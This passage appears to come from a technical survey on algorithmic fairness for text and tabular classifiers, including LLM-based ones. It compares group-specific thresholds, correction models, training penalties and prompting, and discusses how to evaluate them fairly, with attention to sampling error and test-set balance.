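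Four of the five failures at large gaps were measurement problems that disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The fifth involved a random forest, which can almost memorize its training examples. Narla had chosen the thresholds on those same examples, where the forest's scores were unrealistically good, and on new data the gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose thresholds on examples the forest had not seen, the gap fell to 0.7 points. A prompted LLM is less exposed to this problem because it has not been fitted to the developer's examples, but a classifier trained on the LLM's vectors is fully exposed.

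One lending result shows why the ratio between groups is not enough to judge an adjustment. Before the adjustment, the classifier predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest, and afterwards the ratio was 0.97. But the classifier now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4% overall, although only 20% defaulted. The tool chose thresholds to maximize the average of the accuracy on defaulters and on non-defaulters, which the original classifier did not do. Narla's figures for lost accuracy therefore include the effect of this new goal as well as the effect of making the predictions fairer.

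An institution that buys a closed system may only be able to adjust its output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with 168,550 student records from a Canadian college and a model that predicted who would finish their programme. They tried six adjustments, which moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of these adjustments favoured groups that were already ahead, because the code used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

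### When the classifier doesn't know the group

For demographic parity, the attribute-blind form of Menon and Williamson's rule needs estimates of the probability that a comment is toxic and the probability that it is about group A. Gaps in error rates also depend on the true label, so for those the rule needs the joint probability of label and group.

For example, a comment might have a 47% chance of being toxic and about group A, 5% of being toxic and about group B, 33% of being harmless and about group A, and 15% of being harmless and about group B. To narrow the gap in false positive rates, the classifier flags the comment if

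2p(x) − 1 > λ × [P(harmless, A | x) / P(harmless, A) − P(harmless, B | x) / P(harmless, B)]

Here p(x) is the probability that the comment is toxic, 0.52. The left side is the expected gain in correct decisions from flagging it, 0.04. The term in brackets is how much a flag is expected to widen the gap. Harmless comments about groups A and B make up 35% and 45% of all comments, so this term is 0.33/0.35 − 0.15/0.45 = 0.61. With λ = 0.1, the right side is 0.061, which exceeds 0.04, so the comment stays up even though it is more likely toxic than not.

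Inaccurate estimates make the rule less effective. If the classifier can't identify which group a comment mentions, it can't target the correction at the comments that cause the gap.

### Asking a closed model about both label and group

Xian and colleagues get these estimates from the LLM itself. They start from a theoretical result that the best fair classifier needs only the probabilities of the label and the group, so an LLM's internal vectors add nothing if it can supply good probabilities. Under mild conditions, this classifier compares weighted sums of those probabilities.

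For the Adult data, their program asks the LLM three multiple-choice questions about each person: whether they earn more than $50,000, what their sex is if they do, and what their sex is if they don't. It then multiplies the probability of each income level by the probability of each sex at that level. For example, if the LLM gives a 30% chance that a person has a high income and an 80% chance that the person is male given a high income, the joint probability of "high income and male" is 24%. A single question listing all four combinations would also work, but separate questions are easier to answer.

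A biography or comment usually reveals the group, so for these texts the researchers asked about the label and the group independently. For Civil Comments, they asked six questions, one about toxicity and one about each of five religions, because a comment can mention several.

The next step is calibration, in which a logistic regression learns from labelled examples to predict the true combination of label and group from the LLM's answers. The calibrated probabilities, four per person on Adult and ten on ACSIncome, are the input to a small fair classifier. At decision time, the program prompts the LLM with the same questions and passes the answers through the calibration and the small classifier.

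Xian and colleagues tested three ways to train that classifier. Reductions is the exponentiated gradient method that ABCFair also included. They applied MinDiff, the penalty on differences between score distributions, to a small neural network. LinearPost calculates the best weights for the calibrated probabilities directly. They combined each method with four LLMs (Llama 3.1 in its 8B and 70B versions, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o) and five datasets (Adult, ACSIncome, COMPAS, Bias in Bios and Civil Comments). They removed sex and race from the tables and repeated each experiment five times.

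The researchers could also train the same fair classifiers on the internal vectors of the three open models. Training on the probabilities gave higher AUTC scores than training on the vectors, and sometimes higher scores than training on the original table columns. More capable LLMs tended to give better results. The debiased classifiers generally beat the baseline that replaces predictions at random.

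But the researchers deliberately kept the training sets small, with 2,000 examples for Adult and COMPAS and at most 20,000 for the other datasets. With only 2,000 examples, a classifier with 4,096 inputs is much more likely to learn accidental patterns than one with four inputs.

A further test on Adult, with the two Llama models and LinearPost, varied the number of examples from 100 to 20,000. The probabilities gave the best results up to about 1,000 examples, when their results levelled off. The original columns then did best until the internal vectors overtook them. The four probabilities evidently leave out information that a classifier can use once it has enough examples, so they did not meet the theoretical condition of being as good as possible. The method suits a developer who has a few hundred labelled examples or no access to the model's internals.

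Xian and colleagues also checked whether the questions about the group were necessary by training the fair classifiers on the label probabilities alone. This gave worse results in nearly all cases. The exceptions came from COMPAS, Bias in Bios and Civil Comments, where leaving out the group questions did no harm and sometimes helped slightly.

On COMPAS, a classifier that used the LLM's answers to predict race had a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the groups) of only 65.6%, where guessing gives 50%. In Bias in Bios, the probabilities of the 28 occupations already predicted a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 87.7%, so asking the LLM about it added less. The paper doesn't explain the Civil Comments result, but there may have been little to correct, since the false positive gap was tiny from the start.

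The method counts as attribute-blind because it isn't given anyone's group at decision time, but it asks an LLM to guess each person's race or sex. A company might find these guesses harder to defend than the gap between groups it wants to reduce.

### Adding a correction to the scores

A developer can also train a small second model that adjusts the LLM's scores, without estimating the group as a separate step. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, add its output to the original model's:

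corrected logit = original logit + T(x)

The correction T(x) depends on the input alone, so it needs no group label at decision time. Its training objective has one term that keeps the corrected scores close to the originals and another, multiplied by λ, that penalizes a gap between groups. Changing λ requires retraining only the small correction.

For a family of simple models that includes logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues proved that this correction gives the same result as training a new model with the fairness penalty from the start. In their experiments, the two approaches also had similar trade-off curves with more complex models. The correction did better than retraining when few examples had group labels, partly because the term that keeps scores close to the originals needs neither true labels nor group labels.

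Atwood and colleagues at Google DeepMind brought this method to LLM classifiers in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, which they released in 2024 and presented at a workshop in 2025. They multiplied the probabilities from the LLM and the correction model, then rescaled them to add up to one:

P_corrected(y | x) ∝ P_LLM(y | x) × P_correction(y | x)

This is the same as adding logits. If the LLM gives a comment a 60% chance of being toxic, the odds are 1.5. If the correction model's output is 40%, its odds are 0.67. The product is 1, so the corrected probability is 50%. They trained the correction with

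loss = KL(P_corrected ‖ P_LLM) + λ × D

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the corrected probabilities have moved from the LLM's, and D is MinDiff's measure of the difference between the groups' scores on harmless comments.

Before debiasing, PaLM 2 S was biased against comments about Muslims and Jews, but not against comments about some other minorities. The false positive rate for comments about bisexual people was 0.72 times the rate for the majority sexual orientation group, and the rate for comments about gay and lesbian people was 0.90 times that of the majority group.

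Atwood and colleagues compared the correction with three additions to the prompt, which asked the model to be as fair as possible, to be fair about comments that mention religion, or to be fair about the particular group. Each addition either improved the AUC but left the false positive ratio high, or lowered the ratio but reduced the AUC. Without these additions, the false positive rate was 89% higher for comments about Muslims and 48% higher for comments about Jews than for comments about Christians. With them, both rates were still about 40% higher. The correction model narrowed the gap with only a small loss of AUC, and varying λ let the researchers choose how much to narrow it.

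Atwood and colleagues could also add the MinDiff penalty when training the classifier on PaLM 2's internal vectors, and this generally gave a better trade-off than the post-processing correction. The result conflicts with Ţifrea and colleagues' finding that the two approaches perform alike, and with Cruz and Hardt's broader claim that post-processing dominates other methods. Atwood and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their closeness term measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the term in the proof, and the proof doesn't cover how well either model will perform on new comments.

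The correction model doesn't need the LLM's internals. When Atwood and colleagues replaced PaLM 2's vectors with 128-number vectors from a small public model trained on news text, the trade-off was only slightly worse. They also applied a correction trained for PaLM 2 S to the larger PaLM 2 L without retraining it. The correction still narrowed the gap but reduced the AUC more than it had on the original model. A developer who switches LLMs could therefore keep the old correction for a while, though retraining it would be better.

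These results come from one dataset, one family of models and a handful of prompts. The trade-offs appear only as plots of AUC against the false positive ratio, so the small loss of AUC can't be converted into a number of wrong decisions. Atwood and colleagues, like Xian and colleagues, counted a comment as toxic if even one annotator did, which makes their results hard to compare with studies that use the majority label.

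The models are old too. PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and the four LLMs in Xian and colleagues' experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Both methods need only probabilities, so a developer can apply them to any newer model whose probabilities are available, but the gaps and losses may be quite different.

### Changing the trade-off after deployment

A company may have to change how much weight it gives fairness while a classifier is in use, for example because a regulator sets a stricter limit. Group-specific thresholds let it do this without retraining. For demographic parity, the λ in Menon and Williamson's rule sets both thresholds. With λ = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4, the parity gap is 10.8 points and accuracy is 89.3%. With λ = 0.4, they are 0.7 and 0.3, the gap is zero and accuracy is 87.8%. Removing the first nine points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.45 points, and removing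 the rest lowers it by another 1.5. For any limit on the gap, a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets it.

Sakata and Fukuchi train the classifier so that these later adjustments work better. They start with the thresholds for exact parity and ask how much accuracy the classifier regains when the limit on the gap is relaxed. In the example, it starts flagging comments about group A that score just under 0.7, and each adds about 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 correct decisions on average. A comment that scores 0.51 adds only 0.02. Their method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, therefore trains the network to move scores that lie between the ordinary threshold and the parity threshold closer to the parity threshold, while a second term in the training objective keeps the predictions accurate. A larger gain from relaxing the limit is useful only if accuracy at exact parity doesn't fall, and the theorem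 behind the method doesn't guarantee that.

They tested it on two sets of photographs and on Adult and COMPAS. The table shows the hypervolume of each method's trade-off curve, averaged over five runs. FairBayes uses the same adjustable thresholds with ordinary training. FairBiNN builds fairness into training and needs a new network for every setting.

| Dataset | Guidance to Fairest-Boundary | FairBayes | FairBiNN |
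|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.820 | 0.726 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.841 |

The special training did better than ordinary training with the same thresholds on all four datasets, though on Adult the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. It did better than FairBiNN on two datasets and worse on the other two. Resetting the thresholds took between 0.006 and 0.05 seconds, while retraining FairBiNN took from 55 seconds on COMPAS to 37 minutes on CelebA.

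The method requires group membership at decision time, handles only two groups and two classes, and doesn't yet cover equalized odds. Sakata and Fukuchi did not test it on an LLM classifier. For the tables, however, they trained a small network on the fixed vectors of a larger pretrained model, and a developer could try the same with vectors from an LLM.

Thresholds may also need resetting when the data change. Suppose the share of toxic comments about group A falls from 30% to 20%, while toxic and harmless comments look the same as before. With the parity thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3, the classifier now flags 12.4% of the comments about group A and still flags 17.5% of those about group B, so there is now a gap of about five points in the other direction.

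*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) describes a fix for this situation. The developer estimates each group's new base rate from unlabelled data, corrects the scores and chooses new thresholds. To correct a score, the program multiplies its odds by the new odds of the positive class in that group and divides by the old odds. For group A, the factor is 0.25/0.43 = 0.58, which turns a score of 0.70 into 0.58. The correction fails if the comments themselves have changed, for example because users have invented new insults. In that case, the developer needs fresh labels.

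## Putting different strategies on an equal footing

On the Adult census data, Mistral 7B was 80% accurate when researchers chose the examples in its prompt for fairness, while Prost and colleagues' small neural network stayed above 83% when trained with a fairness penalty. This difference doesn't show that penalties are better than prompts, because only the network was trained on the dataset's labels and the two studies measured different fairness gaps. The prompt method also used each person's sex at decision time, which a penalty doesn't require.

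Methods also differ in the access they need and in how much work it takes to try another setting:

| Method | Access to the LLM | Needs the group at decision time | Work for each new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness instruction | Text in and out | No | Run the LLM on every text again |
| Examples chosen by group | Text in and out | Yes | Run the LLM on every text again |
| Group-specific thresholds | Answer probabilities | Yes | Recalculate the thresholds |
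| Correction model | Answer probabilities | No | Retrain a small model |
| Penalty on a classifier trained on vectors | Internal vectors | No | Retrain a small model |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty | Weights | No | Train the LLM again |

The amount of labelled data can also change the ranking, as it did for the inputs that Xian and colleagues tested on Adult. An instruction needs labels only to check the result.

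### Four obstacles to comparison

Defrance and colleagues designed the ABCFair benchmark around four differences that make fairness methods hard to compare: the stage at which a method acts, how researchers define the groups, which fairness measure they use, and whether the output is a decision or a score.

Who can use a debiasing method depends on the stage at which it is applied. A company that buys a finished classifier can't change its training data, and the publisher of a dataset can't control how other people train on it. Group-specific thresholds work on a finished classifier, but they require knowing each person's group, and collecting that information may raise privacy concerns.

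The way groups are defined can change the measured gap tenfold. One of ABCFair's tasks is to predict who has public health insurance. The benchmark measures how far any group's rate departs from the overall rate, as a fraction of the overall rate. For the average scores of a network with no bias mitigation, this figure was 0.046 when the researchers divided people into two groups. It was 0.17 when they considered several attributes, such as race and sex, one at a time, and 0.48 when they considered every combination of attributes.

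Methods are also designed for different fairness measures. Seven of the ten methods in ABCFair can directly equalize the share of positive predictions, but only four can directly equalize true positive rates. A comparison on true positive rates therefore favours those four, although some of the others also did well on it. Measures with the same name can also use different scales. The toxicity classifier's parity gap of 19.5 points becomes 0.46 on ABCFair's relative scale, because one group's share of 31% is 46% above the overall share of 21.25%.

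The ranking of methods can reverse depending on whether they are judged on scores or on yes-or-no decisions. One of the ten methods is Error Parity, Cruz and Hardt's software for group-specific thresholds. With two groups and a limit on the gap in average scores, its AUC was 69.5%, compared with 81.2% for the unmitigated network, while a training penalty did not reduce AUC. On yes-or-no decisions, Error Parity was as accurate as the unmitigated network, at about 78.8%. Only two methods met the tightest limit for several attributes, which was 0.10. Error Parity was 77.5% accurate, while exponentiated gradient reduction was no better than chance, at 49.6%.

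Error Parity probably scores badly on AUC because a threshold discards the order of the comments on each side of it. Losing this order matters if human moderators read the highest-scoring comments first, but not if a platform removes every flagged comment automatically.

### Unprocessing

ABCFair trains the same kind of network for every method. Researchers who compare existing classifiers can't do this, so a better underlying model can be mistaken for better debiasing. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt argue that this had distorted earlier comparisons with post-processing. A second error was requiring post-processing to reduce the gap to exactly zero, mainly because popular software offered only exact equality. Rival methods were allowed to keep some of the gap, which preserved some of their accuracy. Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best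 thresholds for any permitted gap.

A method called unprocessing deals with the first error. It takes a debiased classifier and chooses a new threshold for each group, this time maximizing accuracy and ignoring the gap. The result is roughly the classifier the developer would have had without debiasing. Researchers can then post-process it to whatever gap they want to compare at.

Suppose someone trains a toxicity classifier with a fairness penalty on a newer LLM, and compares it with group-specific thresholds on the old one (the figures for the new model are invented):

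| Classifier | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, unmitigated | 89.75% | 19.5 |
| Old model, group-specific thresholds | 89.3% | 10.8 |
| New model, trained with a penalty | 90.2% | 10.8 |
| The same new model, unprocessed | 91.5% | 19.0 |
| The same new model, unprocessed and then post-processed | 90.9% | 10.8 |

The model trained with the penalty is 0.9 points more accurate than the classifier with thresholds, and also more accurate than the unmitigated classifier. But unprocessing shows that the new model's scores could give an accuracy of 91.5%. The penalty reduced this by 1.3 points, while thresholds on the same scores would have reduced it by only 0.6.

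Post-processing a debiased model's own scores to keep its current gap can't lower its accuracy on the examples used to set the thresholds, because its existing thresholds are among the options. Cruz and Hardt wanted to know whether one model, chosen only for its accuracy, could match every other method at every gap.

The 11 scenarios were five census tasks, each run with four racial groups and again with two, and one medical survey. For each scenario they trained 1,000 models, or 11,000 in total. They used four conventional types of model, alone and with five debiasing methods, for 20 combinations, each trained with 50 random choices of settings. They unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and selected the most accurate. They then post-processed that model to every equalized odds gap from zero upwards, in steps of one point, and compared the results on test data with the 1,000 models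 as originally trained.

In all 11 scenarios, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every gap, within the margin of error. Unprocessing also brought the debiased models to accuracy and gaps similar to those of the ordinary models. It hardly changed the ordinary models, as expected if their scores are well calibrated within each group, because the most accurate threshold for such scores is 0.5 for everyone when both kinds of error count equally.

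Still, in three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a method that debiases during training. These methods evidently helped by producing better scores, possibly because they used more computing power. Exponentiated gradient reduction, for example, took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

Post-processing also had an advantage over any single rival because it could start from the best of 1,000 models, while each combination had only 50 tries. But on two of those five tasks, including ACSIncome, the best model was one of the 50 ordinary boosted-tree models, so a much smaller search would have found it.

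### Whether this holds for LLM classifiers

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data and left text to future work. The theory behind their result, from Hardt and colleagues, requires scores that are close to optimal. Boosted trees probably produce such scores on large census tables. An LLM's raw answers often need recalibration first, and Xian and colleagues doubt they are ever optimal. Other researchers have constructed examples in which post-processing an imperfect model is far from optimal. Cruz and Hardt found no such case in their data, though they suspect that scores may be further from optimal on smaller datasets.

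The bigger obstacle is that group-specific thresholds require knowing which group each case belongs to. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists 12 post-processing methods published between 2010 and 2021, and only three work without the group at decision time. Two of those three work only with a particular type of model. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), models given the group were generally more accurate than attribute-blind models. Post-processing also usually made them fairer than the attribute-blind models, because it didn't have to rely on a guess about the group.

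Atwood and colleagues report the clearest result against post-processing on text. Their training penalty generally beat their post-processing correction model on toxic comments. Neither method used group membership at decision time, so this doesn't contradict Cruz and Hardt's finding about group-specific thresholds. The penalty may also have benefited from better information, because its training objective rewards agreement with the true labels, while the correction model's rewards agreement with the original classifier, including that classifier's mistakes.

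Methods that change the training data have done well on text too. Chen, Ji and Evans chose to study them in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) because Shen and colleagues had found in 2022 that resampling and reweighting narrowed gaps between groups more than penalties or post-processing did. But Xian and colleagues got good trade-offs by adjusting only the LLMs' answers.

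*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined a penalty with post-processing on two tabular datasets, training with the penalty until the gap fell below a set level and then post-processing. The results were usually between those of the two methods used separately.

If a system knows each person's group, its scores are well calibrated and the law allows group-specific thresholds, more elaborate methods should therefore have to beat those thresholds. For text classifiers that don't use group membership, the evidence doesn't favour debiasing at one stage over another. A fair test could follow the same steps as unprocessing but replace the group-specific thresholds with a rule that uses the estimated probability that a person belongs to each group.

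### One prompt against twenty settings

Atwood and colleagues compared three handwritten fairness instructions with methods they ran at many values of λ. They acknowledge that they didn't search exhaustively for prompts and that others might work better.

Suppose a researcher compares one fairness prompt with the best of 20 values of λ, and all 21 classifiers are equally likely to be the best. The prompt will come first only one time in 21. The researcher would conclude that prompts are worse, although the two strategies differed only in the number of attempts.

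Part of the advantage of picking the best of 20 settings is luck on the validation data, and testing on fresh data removes that part. But if some settings are truly better than others, the best of 20 will usually still beat a single attempt on the test data. The researcher should therefore also try 20 versions of the prompt, with different wordings or examples, and select among them on the same validation data by the same rule.

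Strategies that try the same number of settings can need very different amounts of computation. Testing 20 prompt wordings on 20,000 comments takes 400,000 LLM requests, while testing 20 values of λ for a correction model takes 20,000, because the stored answers can be reused for each value. A fair report gives both the number of settings tried and the computation used, so that readers can judge which matters to them.

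The unmitigated classifier needs as much tuning as the debiased ones. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned ordinary image classifiers thoroughly and chose the baseline for its accuracy in both groups instead of its average accuracy. Most specialized debiasing methods did not clearly beat it. The optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and its learning rate strongly affected both accuracy and fairness. Tan and colleagues criticize ABCFair for using fixed settings, which may suit some methods better than others. Their results concern images, but the same objection applies to a text study that tunes only the method it proposes.

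Even a comparison of well-tuned prompts may leave out stronger methods. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* points out that earlier work compared ways of choosing prompt examples with one another but not with conventional debiasing. In its own tests on tabular data, the conventional methods consistently did better.

### Comparing at the same gap and level of access

A single prompt also does badly on any score that summarizes a whole curve. Suppose an instruction gives the toxicity classifier 88.7% accuracy with a parity gap of 10 points. The invented methods P and Q from the earlier comparison reach at most 88.5% at that gap, even if the developer mixes Q's classifiers at random. But if the reference point is the unmitigated classifier's gap and the majority-class accuracy, the prompt's hypervolume is only 0.0083, compared with 0.0129 for P and 0.0121 for Q. Its hypervolume is about a third smaller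 than theirs because it has no operating point at smaller gaps.

The researcher can avoid this by setting the prompt's gap as the limit and comparing the prompt's accuracy with that of the most accurate classifier each other method produces within that limit. The conclusion then applies only to that limit. For example, a company that needs a gap below five points can't use a prompt with a gap of 10, even if it was the most accurate option in the comparison.

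Defrance and colleagues report their results at fixed limits for the same reason. They argue that a real application will have a maximum acceptable gap, so the best method is the most accurate one that stays within it. Reporting several limits is better, because the best method can depend on the limit. In Han and colleagues' comparison on biographies, the best method changed from ADV to DADV when they cut the allowed accuracy loss from ten points to five.

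A classifier that meets the limit on validation data may exceed it on test data, so the report should give the gap on both. The data may not be sufficient to support very strict limits. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) proves that its post-processing algorithm meets a limit with high probability, but only for limits above a certain minimum. Random decisions near a threshold also add variation. Narla got different results from identical runs of Fairlearn's threshold tool until the code also fixed the tool's random seed.

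Results are easiest to use if researchers group them by the access to the model that each method requires. A developer who receives only one-word answers needs to know how instructions compare with removing names or reversing a random share of answers. A developer who also gets probabilities can consider thresholds and correction models, and one with the weights can consider every method. Within each level of access, methods that use group membership should be in a separate table from those that don't. Each table should also state how many labelled examples the methods used. Han and colleagues' checklist also includes the size of each combination of group and label, and how the researchers combined gaps across groups and classes into one number.

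### Methods tuned for the other measure

A method that narrows the gap between groups can make a classifier more sensitive to the words that name those groups. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to detect toxicity in comments that mention women or men. The model flagged comments about women 2.8 points less often than comments about men. But when they made male and female versions of each comment, the model flagged the female version 0.9 points more often.

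Positive numbers in the table mean the classifier flagged comments about women, or female versions, more often. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Training method | Gap between comments about women and men (points) | Net effect of changing male to female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.79 | +0.89 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | −3.02 | +0.25 |
| Reweighting | −1.44 | +1.44 |
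| Undersampling | −1.54 | +1.67 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | −1.76 | +0.33 |
| Undersampling and augmentation | −1.90 | +0.11 |

Reweighting and undersampling (removing examples from overrepresented groups) roughly halved the parity gap but increased the effect of changing the gender in a comment. To narrow the gap, the classifier had to flag more comments about women or fewer about men. Gendered words are the easiest way to tell these comments apart, so training probably made the classifier rely on them more.

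Augmentation had the opposite result. It taught the classifier to ignore the gendered words, but the parity gap remained because comments about women and men also differ in their other words and in how often they are toxic. The gap grew slightly, but by no more than the variation between runs.

The last column shows net effects, so the flip rates may be much higher.

The conflict was milder on Bias in Bios. Augmentation almost eliminated the effect of changing a biography's gender on true positive rates, but hardly narrowed the gaps in true positive rate between real biographies of women and men. Reweighting and undersampling reduced both the effect and the gaps. In a simple model that counts words, the researchers set the weight of every gendered word to zero. Changing a biography's gender then had no effect, but most occupations still had a gap because other words in the biographies also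 signal gender.

A study that reports only one of the two measures will therefore favour the methods that target it. Combining reweighting or undersampling with augmentation improved both measures on the toxic comments. On the biographies, undersampling lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points, with or without augmentation, while the other methods stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary training. The researchers did some extra tuning on the combined methods, because the recipe that worked on the biographies did poorly on the comments and they had to try others.

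A developer who cares about both measures can set a limit on each before comparing accuracy. With limits of 2 points on the parity gap and 0.5 points on the net effect, only the two combined methods in the table qualify.

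## Test data, sampling error and what average accuracy hides

Even when methods have the same access and the same number of settings, a comparison can mislead if the test data differ from real data or contain too few people from one group. Average accuracy can also stay high while performance gets worse for one group, the rarer class or the model's most confident predictions.

### Prompted LLMs and conventional methods on the same tasks

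In April 2026, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compared eight ways of choosing examples for a prompt with eight conventional debiasing methods. The six tasks were predicting income (Adult) and rearrest (COMPAS), each with sex or race as the protected attribute, and credit card default, with sex or age. GPT-4o-mini classified people from prompts with 16 examples. The conventional methods used four types of model trained on 80% of the data.

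The conventional methods were about 76% accurate, compared with 69% for the prompt methods, a relative difference of 11.1%. On average, their demographic parity gaps were 48.3% smaller and their true positive gaps 59.6% smaller. Much of this fairness advantage came from COMPAS with race, where the average parity gap was 38.9 points for the prompt methods and 11.6 for the conventional ones. Without that task, the conventional methods' parity gaps were about 31% smaller.

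The weakest prompt methods also lower the average for all prompt methods. One of them flipped the labels of the examples, which reduced accuracy on COMPAS to 52% with sex as the protected attribute and 44% with race. But even the best prompt methods did not give the best results. On Adult with sex as the protected attribute, the prompt method with the smallest parity gap had a gap of 8.8 points and 81.7% accuracy, while adversarial training had a gap of 4.8 points and 84.1% accuracy. Using GPT-5 and three other stronger LLMs did not change the overall result on Adult, the only dataset on which the researchers tried them.

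Sixteen examples are a tiny part of the training data, so the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on all of it. Fine-tuning on debiased data gave 11.2% higher accuracy than the prompt methods and a 42.3% smaller parity gap. This brought the LLMs roughly level with the conventional methods. The LLMs were significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance but in none of the 18 comparisons of fairness. The researchers used a single split of the data for fine-tuning and repeated only the evaluation, so these results don't show how much another training run would have differed.

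### What a balanced test set changes

Earlier studies had reported better results for prompt methods, often on test sets with equal numbers of people in every combination of group and label. To see whether this balancing mattered, the researchers drew 512 people from the Adult dataset in equal proportions and another 512 at random. On the random sample, the prompt methods' average parity gap was 138.4% larger, at 12.8 points instead of 5.4. The true positive gap was 49.7% larger, and the average of the true positive and false positive gaps was 36.2% larger. Accuracy was also higher, at about 79% instead of 73%.

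Balancing can move both axes of a trade-off plot without any change in the classifier. Suppose half the comments about each group in the toxicity example were toxic, and the classifier kept its true positive and false positive rates:

share flagged, group A = ½ × 80% + ½ × 10% = 45%

share flagged, group B = ½ × 70% + ½ × 5% = 37.5%

The parity gap falls from 19.5 to 7.5 points because the groups now have the same base rate. Accuracy falls from 89.75% to 83.75%, and the accuracy of a classifier that labels everything harmless falls from 80% to 50%. The equalized odds gap stays at 10 points.

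By the same reasoning, balancing Adult should have changed the true positive gaps only by chance. The average gap for sex rose from 8.0 points on the random sample to 8.6 on the balanced one. For race, it rose from 7.6 to 16.2 points, and small group sizes are a likely reason. About one in seven people in Adult is not White, so a random sample of 512 contains about a dozen non-White people with high incomes. A true positive rate from a dozen people has a standard error of around 14 points.

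Balancing the test data can even reverse the apparent effect of debiasing on accuracy. Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, trained classifiers to tell happy tweets from sad ones. In the training data, mood was associated with whether the tweet was in African American or Standard American English. Debiasing reduced accuracy on test data with the same association, but increased it when both varieties were equally common within each mood. A developer who expects the association to persist after deployment should rely on the first test, since the second estimates the effect of debiasing if the association disappears.

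### The sampling error of a gap

A gap is the difference between two estimates, so it inherits the errors of both. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of 200 harmless comments about one group and 5% of 2,000 about another. The standard error of the 5-point gap is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) = 2.18 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.7 to 9.3 points. The 200 comments about the smaller group account for 95% of the variance, so collecting ten times as many comments about the larger group would barely narrow the interval. Increasing the smaller group's sample to about 950 comments would halve the interval's width.

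With many groups, the largest measured gap is also biased upward. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless comments about each of ten groups, and the test set has 200 such comments per group. The measured rates will still differ by chance, and the gap between the highest and lowest will average about 6.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.4 if there were only two groups.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that several common summaries of gaps have this upward bias, and used simulations to show it in the others they tested. They warn that developers may give up accuracy to close gaps that are partly or wholly noise. The upward bias may also explain some of the tenfold increase that Defrance and colleagues saw when they divided people into more groups.

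Lum and colleagues correct the bias by measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part expected from sampling error. If r is a group's measured rate, s its standard error and K the number of groups, then

corrected variance = Σ(r − average r)² / (K − 1) − Σs² / K

Researchers usually put an interval around such a number with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test data and recalculates the result for each one. But this resampling adds a second layer of noise. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, 95% bootstrap intervals for this variance never contained the true value, even with the correction above. After they subtracted both layers of noise, more than 99% of the intervals contained it.

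They then tested a gradient-boosted classifier on Adult. Without the correction, the intervals indicated that true positive rates differed by race and by age. With it, the intervals included zero, which is consistent with equal rates but does not prove them.

### Why pairs give more precise answers

Counterfactual pairs need a different calculation because the two versions in each pair are nearly identical. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs of job applications, 30 pairs flipped in favour of the White-sounding name and 10 in favour of the Black-sounding one, a net effect of 2 points. If the classifier invites about 20% of applicants, treating the pairs as 2,000 unrelated applications gives a 95% interval of about −1.5 to 5.5 points. A paired calculation, which counts only the flips as variation, gives an interval of about 0.8 to 3.2 points.

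The same calculation works for comparing accuracy before and after debiasing, because both classifiers label the same comments. If debiasing corrects 30 errors among 2,000 comments and introduces 50 new ones, accuracy falls by one percentage point, with a margin of error of 0.9 points either way. Treating the two accuracies as independent would roughly double the margin, and the loss could no longer be distinguished from sampling error.

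A researcher still has to compare the rate of flips with a baseline for the model's own inconsistency. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88% of its assessments after counterfactual edits, but its baseline was 9.00%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed only 5.41%, but its baseline was 1.33%, so its excess over the baseline was about twice DeepSeek-R1's.

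### Seeds, prompts and lucky points

Confidence intervals for a finished classifier don't include variation between training runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of LLMs for speech, changing the random seed for training moved most of the fairness measures more than a 2.7-fold change in compression did. Ordinary validation identified seeds with unstable performance but missed those with unstable fairness. A developer therefore needs several training runs at each value of λ to know how far the trade-off curve might move.

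For prompted models, the wording of the prompt has a similar effect. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested 13 LLMs on two fairness benchmarks, using 22 ways of constructing the prompt. These superficial choices caused most of the variation in fairness scores, even after allowing for randomness between runs. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, recommends reporting results for a family of prompts, along with the number of samples, the policy on seeds and uncertainty intervals.

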